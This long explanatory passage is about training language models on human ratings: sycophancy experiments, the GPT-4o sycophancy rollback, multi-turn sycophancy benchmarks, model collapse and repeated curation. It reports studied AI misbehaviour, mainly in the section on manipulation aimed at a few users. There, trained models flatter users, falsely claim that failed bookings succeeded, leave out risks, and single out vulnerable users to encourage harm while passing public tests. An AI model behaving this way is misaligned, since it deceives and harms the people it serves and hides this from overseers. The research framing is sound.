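Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot tended to endorse what they had done. These participants rated its answers 9% higher than the other group did, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

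Some of these participants may have been in the right. In a companion experiment, 804 people read stories about someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They again rated the sycophantic answer 9% higher, so a thumbs-up would have rewarded the worse advice.

People also pick sycophantic chatbots when they can compare them with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

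In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found evidence that people do not generally like flattery. They asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's initial leaning. A version prompted to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely to do so, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

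The ordinary chatbot's advice also moved people's choices away from their initial leanings on average. Conlon and Schwardmann think its useful information outweighed its flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people further toward their initial leanings.

These results are compatible if people like some validation but dislike too much. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports this reading. Participants rated their satisfaction with an ordinary chatbot at 4.41 out of 5 on average, higher than with either of two deliberately sycophantic versions, and rated an objective version at 3.76. Training on approval might therefore avoid extreme flattery but still produce a level that is bad for users. The right level probably also depends on the subject, since people may want more support after a quarrel than when choosing an investment.

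### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers and that this likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

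A small change in reward weights can be enough to teach a model to flatter. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.4 above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1 point higher. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.12 higher overall. If the primary reward's share drops to 70%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, so training favors flattery even though the thumbs reward is no more biased than before.

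OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination with the others. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that putting a short user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points, so memory is a plausible contributor. OpenAI's report contains no experiment that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

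The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts before release, and in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no prelaunch test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable results and launched because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong.

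The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. To limit the damage, it changed the system prompt that night, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Using approval for both training and testing

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. The thumbs ratings had also become part of the training reward. Because user approval helped both to train the model and to justify its release, any bias toward flattery in the training signal was also in the test.

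Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of honest criticisms and 70% of flattering answers. A model that learns to replace criticism with flattery will score 10 percentage points higher in approval in an A/B test. Testing on ten times as many users reduces the random error but not the bias, so the developer becomes more confident in a misleading result. Asking the same users to compare two answers side by side doesn't help much if they still prefer the flattering one.

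The expert testers were a more independent check because they knew OpenAI's written principles for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy, and they weren't asking for advice about their own lives. But there were far fewer of them and their objection was vague, so it was easy to set aside. Meta's experiment with heart reactions also used the same signal for training and testing, but separate scores for helpfulness and safety showed what got worse as hearts increased.

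After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. These changes add evidence that doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, but they could have the same bias as other users unless they are asked about more than whether they like the model.

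OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users come to regret. A café owner whose business fails after six months may think less of the chatbot that praised the plan. It will help less with someone who never apologizes to a friend because a chatbot told them they were right, since they may stay satisfied with that advice for years.

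### How current models score

Simple tests for sycophancy no longer reveal much. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that recent models showed zero or near-zero sycophancy on questions modeled on those of Sharma and colleagues, and takes this as a sign that the questions have become too easy.

Results differ in longer conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a language model plays a user who is wrong and keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. The test has 100 questions that contain a false assumption and 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype. The model being tested fails if it asserts the false assumption or the stereotype as a general truth.

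| | False assumption, 5 turns | False assumption, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Few real users argue for 25 turns, so these figures aren't estimates of everyday failure rates. The figures for false assumptions also include 2 to 8 questions per model that the model didn't know the correct answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, although its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 88% of a sample of 100 turns.

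Tang and colleagues found that, in models with visible reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analyzed. These cases look more like deception than ignorance, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

Sycophancy shows no clear trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Google's Gemini, where higher is worse. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no steady increase. Differences between models are much larger than changes over time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without a user profile and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%, so current training methods do not inevitably produce a high rate.

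### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A model can have a low average score for bad behavior and still behave badly with a few people. Williams and colleagues showed how training on user feedback could produce such a model. They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and trained it with repeated rounds of KTO in four environments they built, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

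- **Therapy-style talk.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approves of answers that encourage it. The model learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice about actions.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they try it, they have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks.
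- **Politics.** The user's question reveals an opinion, and the model learned to agree strongly with it, however extreme.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost all of these situations. The team also found large increases in harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not every real user would reward harmful encouragement, so the team varied the share who did in the therapy-style environment. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the background information hinted that these users were gullible, but the result also held without that hint.

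Such a small share is enough because the model doesn't have to trade one group's approval for another's. As in the formula for the optimal policy, each prompt is treated separately, so if the prompt shows which kind of user is asking, the model earns the highest reward by giving each kind the answer it approves of. Even if the model harmed every vulnerable user, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 harmful ones.

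Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working. Even without the safety data, test scores often didn't change after harmful training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

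The other remedy was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was best in every environment. In the booking environment, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which GPT-4o mini often failed to recognize as harmful. In the therapy-style environment, GPT-4o mini caught most of the obvious harm, but the borderline conversations that remained could still teach the model to encourage harmful behavior.

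When the team let a trained model reason privately before answering a vulnerable user, it almost always justified the harmful answer as being for the user's own good, so reading the model's reasoning was not an easy way to catch such answers.

### What simulated users can establish

With simulated users, researchers control what earns a thumbs-up, so they can determine how a known flaw in the feedback affects the trained model. These experiments show that a model trained with KTO can learn to find and exploit such a flaw even when few users' feedback contains it, and that two sensible safeguards can fail. Simulation also avoids exposing real people to harmful behavior, such as a chatbot learning to encourage drug use among users who might follow its advice.

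The experiments by Williams and colleagues can't establish how many real users reward harmful answers, because the team instructed the simulated users to reward them. The team calls its setup for advice about actions unrealistic, and argues only that some minority of real users plausibly gives feedback like this. The simulated users' ratings were also the model's main source of reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined user signals with other rewards that could discourage harmful answers.

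Real feedback is also much sparser than the simulated feedback. If 2% of users are vulnerable and they react to 0.1% of messages, the rate at which Meta AI's users gave hearts, a million messages would draw only about 20 reactions from them. The simulations don't show whether that is too few for a model to learn to single these users out, or whether it could learn to by generalizing from other users who respond to similar encouragement.

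Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' study of real people as supporting evidence. The later re-examination weakens that support, and the study measured mistaken verdicts about stories and programs, not harm to the people giving the feedback. The GPT-4o update did affect real users, but OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether the model treated vulnerable people differently.

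## Whether ratings can replace original human data

A developer could save a lot of money by replacing new human writing with model-generated answers that raters have picked as good, because picking an answer takes a person less time than writing one. But even if the raters never fell for flattery or a confident tone, the model would still be training on its own output, which tends to make models worse.

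### How model collapse happens

In model collapse, each new generation of a model is trained on too little of the rare content in the original data and inherits the previous generation's errors.

Suppose one in every 1,000 original texts is about a certain rare disease, and the first model learns that share exactly. If the developer samples 1,000 texts from this model to train the next one, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none do, the next model and its successors never write about it. When this process is repeated, the chance that the topic has vanished is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten, even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly. Sampling errors don't cancel out, because even a topic that has become more common by luck can later disappear, and then it can't come back.

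Errors accumulate in a similar way. If one model gets the dose of a drug wrong, the next model learns the wrong dose as fact and adds its own mistakes. If each generation gets wrong 1% of the facts that the previous one had right, about 10% are wrong after ten generations. Unlike overoptimization, which requires a flawed reward, model collapse can happen without any reward.

The best-known evidence comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), which found that training indiscriminately on model outputs causes irreversible defects and makes rare content disappear. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) followed the same approach with Llama 3 8B and Wikipedia text. Over five generations, the model became steadily worse at predicting human-written text it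 had not seen.

### Keeping the original data

Collapse is most severe when each generation's outputs replace the data before them. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when developers kept the original data and added each generation's outputs to it. If ten generations each add as much text as there was originally, the original texts make up only an eleventh of the total, but they still include those about the rare disease.

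How reassuring this is depends on what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean test error that grows without limit. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if it does worse than the one that generated its training data. Accumulating data can prevent unlimited growth in error and still leave a model slightly worse than its predecessor. Luo and colleagues also cite later work in which some collapse persisted unless the synthetic share of the data shrank toward zero.

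Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of the generated text, as in RLHF, for future work. Filtering might do more than limit the damage, since the selected outputs could be better than what the model usually writes.

### Checking answers instead of writing them

Feng and colleagues tested this on computing the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task where a program can check every answer exactly. They trained a model on 200,000 solved examples and had it propose up to 50 answers to each new problem. The table shows how often the answer was close enough to the correct one, at three levels of strictness.

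| | Within 2% | Within 1% | Within 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.9% | 20.2% | 2.4% |
| The model's own favorite of 50 | 65.9% | 19.2% | 2.4% |
| The most accurate of 50 | 90.4% | 60.4% | 22.9% |

The model often produced a good answer but couldn't select it from among its answers. Someone who could recognize good answers, even without being able to compute them, could therefore teach the model which ones were good.

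A checker doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for an idealized case in which a model learns to answer yes-or-no questions from unlimited synthetic data. Let p be the share of the synthetic answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a correct answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training on the kept answers succeeds if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

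This is the same as p × ψ < (1 − p) × φ, which means that more correct answers than wrong ones survive the check. If this holds, the new model gets every question right, because it learns the majority answer and the errors average out. If more wrong answers survive, it learns the wrong answers instead.

The invented raters described earlier approve 90% of correct answers, 40% of plain wrong ones and 70% of polished wrong ones. If the wrong answers are plain, training succeeds as long as fewer than 69% of the synthetic answers are wrong. If they are polished, the limit falls to 56%, not much better than the 50% limit with no checking.

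The theorem uses the same two rates for every question, but real raters are better on some topics than others. Raters who share a misconception about vaccines might approve mostly wrong answers on that topic and still meet the theorem's condition overall. A language model trained on their ratings could then learn the misconception while improving on other topics.

Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the eigenvalue answers. Without checking, a model trained on 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times as many as in the original training set, was still worse than the model that generated them. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried checkers that kept every correct answer and a random share of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the old one once that share fell to roughly 54%. Because the generator's measured accuracy was 20.2%, only about a third of the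 training answers were correct at that point. This was presumably enough because the wrong answers erred in different directions.

In their second experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. A new model trained on the best eighth of these generated summaries did better than one trained on every human-written summary in the dataset.

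This is weaker evidence for replacing human writing than it first appears, because the best summaries were picked by counting the words each one shared with a professional summary of the same article. The selection therefore required a human-written summary for every article. The same word count also measured the final result, which may favor a model trained on summaries chosen to score well on it.

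Selection without the human summaries gave mixed results. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to choose among Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Using Llama 2 itself to choose worked better and produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the articles, most of which the original model had not seen in training. People wrote those articles, so the prompts still contained original human data.

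### What repeated selection does to a model

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when a developer repeats the cycle of generating, selecting and retraining. They got the idea from image generators such as Midjourney, where users see four pictures for each prompt and pick one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in public training sets.

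In each round, the model produces K answers, and a person picks one according to the Bradley-Terry model extended to more than two options:

chance of picking an answer = exp(r of that answer) / (sum of exp(r) over all K answers)

The next model then learns to imitate the picked answers. When K is very large, the sum is close to K times the average of exp(r) over everything the model produces, whichever answers happen to come up. An answer's share of the picks is therefore its current probability, multiplied by exp(r) and divided by that average:

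new probability = old probability × exp(r) / (average exp(r))

The average is the same for every answer, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds, each answer has been multiplied by exp(r) t times:

probability after t rounds = initial probability × exp(t × r) / Z

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with r/β in place of t × r. So t rounds of selection give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t, even though no one trains a reward model or shows the model a rejected answer.

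Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. People choosing between them pick the better one two times out of three. Each round of selection doubles the odds that the model gives the better answer, so after five rounds they have risen from 1 to 1 to 32 to 1. The model now gives the better answer 97% of the time, although a third of people would still pick the other one.

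Choosing from fewer samples slows this down. With K = 2, the same five rounds raise the odds to only about 6 to 1, because the two samples are often the same answer, which leaves nothing to choose between.

The equivalence with RLHF also means that each round of selection and retraining weakens the restraint. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, which is low enough for a rare, overrated answer to dominate the model's output. A developer who selects and retrains on a regular schedule may reach this level of optimization without ever deciding to.

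### Rising reward and shrinking diversity

The same formula shows how quickly the reward rises. With many samples to choose from,

new average of exp(r) = old average + variance of exp(r) / old average

In the example, exp(r) can be set to 1 for the worse answer and 2 for the better one. Its average starts at 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, so the first round raises the average by 0.25 / 1.5, to 1.67. Selection improves the model only while its answers differ in reward, and selection eventually removes those differences. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average approaches the highest reward the initial model can reach, while the variance shrinks to zero.

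In theory, this doesn't affect differences that raters don't care about, because two answers that tie for the highest reward keep their relative odds. But exact ties are rare. With a reward gap of 0.1, people prefer one answer only 52.5% of the time, yet after 20 rounds the odds in its favor are more than 7 to 1. With a finite number of samples, even tied answers can disappear by chance, like the texts about the rare disease.

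Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated the loss of diversity with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and trained on the 2,500 they kept. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an airplane, the model eventually produced almost only airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, which wasn't meant to favor a particular one. The classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some of them. A human rater who finds certain topics easier to judge could have the same effect.

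Selection also can't introduce new answers. In the formula, an answer with an initial probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so in practice the limit is how many samples raters see. If the model would write the correct answer once in a billion attempts and raters see a thousand, they will almost certainly never see it.

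### Mixing in original data

Ferbach and colleagues also studied training on a mixture of selected outputs and original data. If half the training data is original in every round, no answer can fall below half its original frequency. In the two-answer example with many samples, the better answer's share settles at 64% instead of approaching 100%. The average reward ends up higher than in the original data but far below the maximum.

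There is a proven limit on how far the model can drift when selected data makes up less than 1/K of the mixture, where K is the number of answers people choose between. With four answers, that means less than a quarter. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, where a third of the data was selected images, the proportions of the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and then leveled off.

So original data acts much like a KL penalty, and it has the same drawback of preserving bad answers along with good ones. The proofs also hold if the fixed part of the mixture consists of outputs saved from the first model instead of original data, so saved outputs can also keep a model from drifting. However, teaching a model what the first one never learned requires human writing or some other outside source.

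### How much a rating can convey

Information theory puts a number on this difference. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't carry more than one bit, and it usually carries less:

- If 90% of answers get a thumbs-up, the average rating carries 0.47 bits, because most ratings are no surprise.
- If users give hearts to 0.1% of messages, as Meta AI's users did, the average message yields about 0.01 bits.
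- If half of all answers are correct and a rater judges each one rightly 75% of the time, a verdict carries only 0.19 bits about correctness.

Picking the best of four answers conveys up to 2 bits, and picking the best of a thousand about 10.

A written answer carries far more information than a rating. If a model gives each token in a 200-token answer a probability of one in four, the answer carries 400 bits that the model couldn't have predicted. Much of this is wording that no reader would care about, so the 400 bits don't make the answer worth 400 ratings. Its value depends on whether it contains what the model is missing.

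Suppose a model assigns equal probability to each of 100 years in which a local bridge might have been built. A person who writes down the correct year supplies the missing 6.6 bits. If the person can only mark guesses right or wrong, the model needs about 50 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one, because each wrong guess rules out only one year. For a ten-digit phone number, with every number equally likely, guessing would be impractical because it would take about five billion tries on average.

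Ratings work much better when the model can already produce a good answer. If it has narrowed a date to two years, one reliable rating is enough to choose between them. If it can write both a rude refusal and a polite one, a few hundred ratings can show which people prefer, and the model can apply that preference to thousands of other refusals. The eigenvalue model could often produce a good answer too, since at least one of its 50 candidates was usable 60% of the time.

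### Hostile raters and neighboring models

The guarantee of rising reward assumes that everyone who selects answers has the same preferences and that the model learns only from its own outputs. Later work drops these assumptions one at a time.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to pick bad answers on a rival's platform. They find that the rival's model still improves from round to round if the hostile raters' reward is positively correlated with that of ordinary users, but may not if the correlation is negative.

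In the two-answer example, the hostile raters might favor the worse answer as strongly as everyone else favors the better one. With many samples to choose from, the better answer still takes over completely if fewer than a third of the raters are hostile. If 40% are hostile, its share settles at 80%, and if 50% are, its share never rises above half. A negative correlation therefore removes the guarantee, but the better answer can still take over when the hostile group is small.

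Because the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's motives, users who sincerely prefer an answer that confirms a false belief have the same effect as hired saboteurs, and such users are probably much more common. Wei and Zhang also show that the reward can end up below its level in the original data even when original data is mixed in.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) examines models that train on one another's outputs, which easily happens when developers collect text and images from the web. It finds that selecting more data to suit a model's own users can make the model suit those users less.

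In the main experiment, two image models trained on a mixture of original and selected pictures. One model's users liked warm colors and the other's liked cool ones. The researchers then increased the share of selected pictures in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%. When at most 30% of that model's synthetic data came from the other model, the extra selection made its pictures warmer, as intended. When the share from the other model was largest, the extra selection made its pictures cooler.

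A direct conflict between two groups of users makes this result easier to get. Zhang and colleagues also claim that selection can backfire when it pushes a model in a helpful direction, and give a small example with a text model and an image model. But with that example's numbers, small deviations from the predicted end point grow from round to round, so repeated training wouldn't settle there.

Their test with language models showed a weaker effect. One model learned to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, and each trained only on data from the other's task. The models' rewards on their own tasks hardly changed. The danger is therefore plausible but not yet demonstrated for language models.

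### Keeping up the gains

Repeated selection can also stall when the raters are reliable and the model trains only on its own outputs. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the number of examples selected in each round. The formula for repeated selection assumes unlimited samples, but real training sets are finite, so each round adds some random error.

The simplest case is a model with a single adjustable number, whose best value is 0. In one version, each round of selection halves the model's error on average but also adds a random error with variance 1/(2n), where n is the number of selected examples. If n stays the same, the variance of the model's error settles at 2/(3n). With 100 examples per round, the typical error never drops below about 0.08. The best plan under a fixed budget is to double the number of examples each round, because later rounds correct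 most of the error added early on but not the error added at the end.

Yang and colleagues tested this on math word problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model wrote solutions, a program kept those with the correct final answer, and the model trained on them. The table gives final accuracy at three levels of difficulty. For the constant and steadily growing amounts, it shows the best of three settings.

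| Selected examples per round | Standard | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Constant | 64.0% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Growing steadily | 64.2% | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Doubling | 65.7% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

Doubling clearly helped on the harder problems but made little difference on the others. In a second experiment, on removing noise from images, models trained with a constant amount stopped improving and then got worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They don't report a similar reversal for the math problems.

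The doubling plan started with 2,560 examples, so the sixth round required about 82,000. This kind of growth is feasible when a program does the checking, but a team of annotators working at a steady pace can only deliver a constant amount.

Luo and colleagues kept all the data from earlier rounds, including the original human examples, and retrained the same starting model on the growing collection each time. In every round the current model wrote new questions, and GPT-5 mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, checked and corrected the answers. They compared Self-Instruct, a standard way of having a model write new questions, with KITE, their own method. KITE writes questions about skills the model is weak in, and keeps those on which the model wavers between several plausible answers. These are average scores on four reasoning tests after five rounds:

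| | Starting model | Human data only | With Self-Instruct | With KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

For all five models, adding Self-Instruct data gave worse results than using the human data alone, even though a stronger model had checked the answers. The likely reason is that a model without guidance tends to write questions about what it already does well. Luo and colleagues found that training on synthetic data improved some strong skills but further weakened some weak ones, such as algebra, a decline that an average score can hide.

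KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1 percentage points. When the team continued training one model to nine rounds, the model kept improving by smaller and smaller amounts. So model-written data can add something to human data over many rounds, but the gains can't be credited to ratings alone. GPT-5 mini supplied corrected answers as well as verdicts, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the models partly learned from GPT-5 mini.

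### What ratings can and can't replace

In each successful experiment with language models or eigenvalues, selection used information the original model didn't have. The eigenvalue checker used the exact solutions. The news summary experiments used professional summaries or unfamiliar articles, the math experiments used an answer key, and KITE used a stronger model. Human raters can also add information if they know the subject or look things up, but only as much as their choices between answers convey.

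Ratings can replace many of the example answers that developers would otherwise pay people to write. If a model already gives a good answer some of the time, having people pick out that answer teaches it much the same thing as having them write one, and often costs less. This applies to tone, format and following instructions, and to problems the model solves only on some attempts.

Ratings are a poor replacement for human text about things the model has never encountered, such as last month's change in the tax rules or the vocabulary of a language that barely appears in its training data. They also can't bring back rare content that the model lost in earlier rounds of training, so developers have good reason to keep the original data even if they stop adding to it. Raters can't decide which questions a model should practice on if they see only the questions it has written.

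User signals have an advantage over ratings of model-written questions because every thumbs-up comes with a prompt that a person wrote. That prompt is original human data, which shows what people currently ask about and may contain facts that are new to the model. A complaint in the next message can also supply the right answer. If a user replies that the filing deadline has moved to May, the developer learns the correct deadline, whereas from a thumbs-down the developer would learn only that the answer was wrong.

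## What goes wrong when ratings are few

Ratings can correct a model only on the kinds of answers that people have rated. They can be scarce in several ways, and collecting more solves only some of the resulting problems.

### Four kinds of scarcity

A developer may have few ratings in total. Suppose a start-up's chatbot answers a million messages a month and gets hearts at Meta AI's rate of 0.1%, which is 1,000 hearts a month. The start-up would need more than eight years to collect the 100,000 examples with hearts that Han and colleagues used to train their love classifier. If it used a few thousand instead, its reward model would make larger random errors, and training the chatbot against that model would start to do harm sooner.

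Another developer may have plenty of ratings but only one or two per answer. If 70% of people would approve of an answer, a single rater rejects it 30% of the time, and a majority of five raters still rejects it 16% of the time. A developer who uses the ratings to pick individual training examples will therefore throw out some good answers and keep some bad ones. These errors matter less for a reward model, which can pool ratings of thousands of similar answers.

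Ratings can also be scarce in a particular subject or language. A set of 100,000 comparisons might include only 50 in Swahili, so the reward model would score Swahili answers mostly by what raters liked in English. That may work for factual accuracy but not for politeness. The failure would be hard to see in the overall approval rate, because if Swahili makes up 1% of traffic, a 20-point drop in its approval rate lowers the overall rate by only 0.2 points.

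Rare subjects can also add up to a large share of prompts. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) sorted 5,000 prompts from a public dataset into topics, and their method left 2,442 of them outside any topic large enough to analyze. User signals are also spread unevenly across topics. Han and colleagues saw hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a reward model trained on hearts would learn little about tax questions.

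Finally, few of the raters may be able to judge the answer. Suppose 60% of laypeople prefer a polished wrong answer about drug interactions to a plain correct one, but only 5% of pharmacists do. If pharmacists give 5% of the ratings, 57% of all ratings favor the wrong answer. Pharmacists would have to give more than 18% of the ratings for a majority to favor the correct answer.

Sometimes a user can judge a response when an AI cannot. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they had the user's feedback. AI judges often preferred the versions written without that feedback, and they frequently misjudged the cases that the model had failed to fix alone. An AI judge that replaces a missing expert may therefore miss the same problems as the model it judges.

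### Why quality peaks earlier

Suppose raters don't care whether an answer uses bullet points. In 100 comparisons of equally good answers, the ones with bullets could easily win 55 times by chance. A reward model that fits this result overrates bullets by 0.2, and with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the trained policy uses them 88% of the time instead of half the time. With 10,000 comparisons, an equally unlucky result would have bullets winning 50.5% of the time, so the error would be 0.02 and the policy would use bullets 55% of the time.

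A reward model has to learn the value of many such habits at once, so a small dataset will almost certainly lead it to overrate some. Early in training, the policy also learns what raters really want, and true quality rises. The more the errors affect the reward, the sooner the harm they do outweighs this improvement.

For best-of-n sampling, the true gain was d × (α − β × d), which peaks at d = α / (2β). This β is a parameter of the curve, not the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues interpret random error in the reward model as lowering α. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. If a smaller dataset lowers α to 0.6, the gain peaks at 0.45 when d is 1.5, or the best of about 25 answers. A developer who still chose the best of 1,400 would gain only 0.25.

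Comparisons are often scarcest among very good answers, because the starting policy seldom produces them. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models were poorly calibrated on high-scoring answers, apparently for lack of data. Optimization pushes the policy toward those high-scoring answers.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need many fewer comparisons to start improving, although the team notes that this contradicted some of its other results. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the team found no simple formula for how α and β change with the number of comparisons.

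Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

The 2,000 figure comes from GPT-3-era models and a simulated rater, so it shouldn't be read as a general minimum. Aouad and colleagues, who trained Qwen 3 models on as few as 600 comparisons, report no such threshold. The best gains from ten of their reward models lie close to one smooth curve, and about three of the ten were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer. The difference may be that newer models have learned more about good answers before they are trained on any ratings.

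Aouad and colleagues also added noise to the simulated rater, which changed 33.6% of its labels. For the smallest reward model, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, still explained 95.1% of the variation in the best gain. The noise was milder than the 33.6% suggests, because a Bradley-Terry rater mostly flips labels on pairs that are nearly equal in quality.

The smallest datasets had few prompts as well as few comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the set of 600 covered only two prompts. The curve therefore can't show how well 600 comparisons on 600 different prompts would have worked.

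Their theory suggests that the average gain has a lower ceiling in rare subjects. The ceiling depends on p × M, where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt and M is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling is about 45% lower at p = 0.001 than at p = 1, and the recommended KL limit, which grows with log(pM), is about 2.3 instead of 9.2. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure, so the exact values mean little. But a single KL limit that suits common subjects will probably be too loose for rare ones, where the reward model is least reliable.

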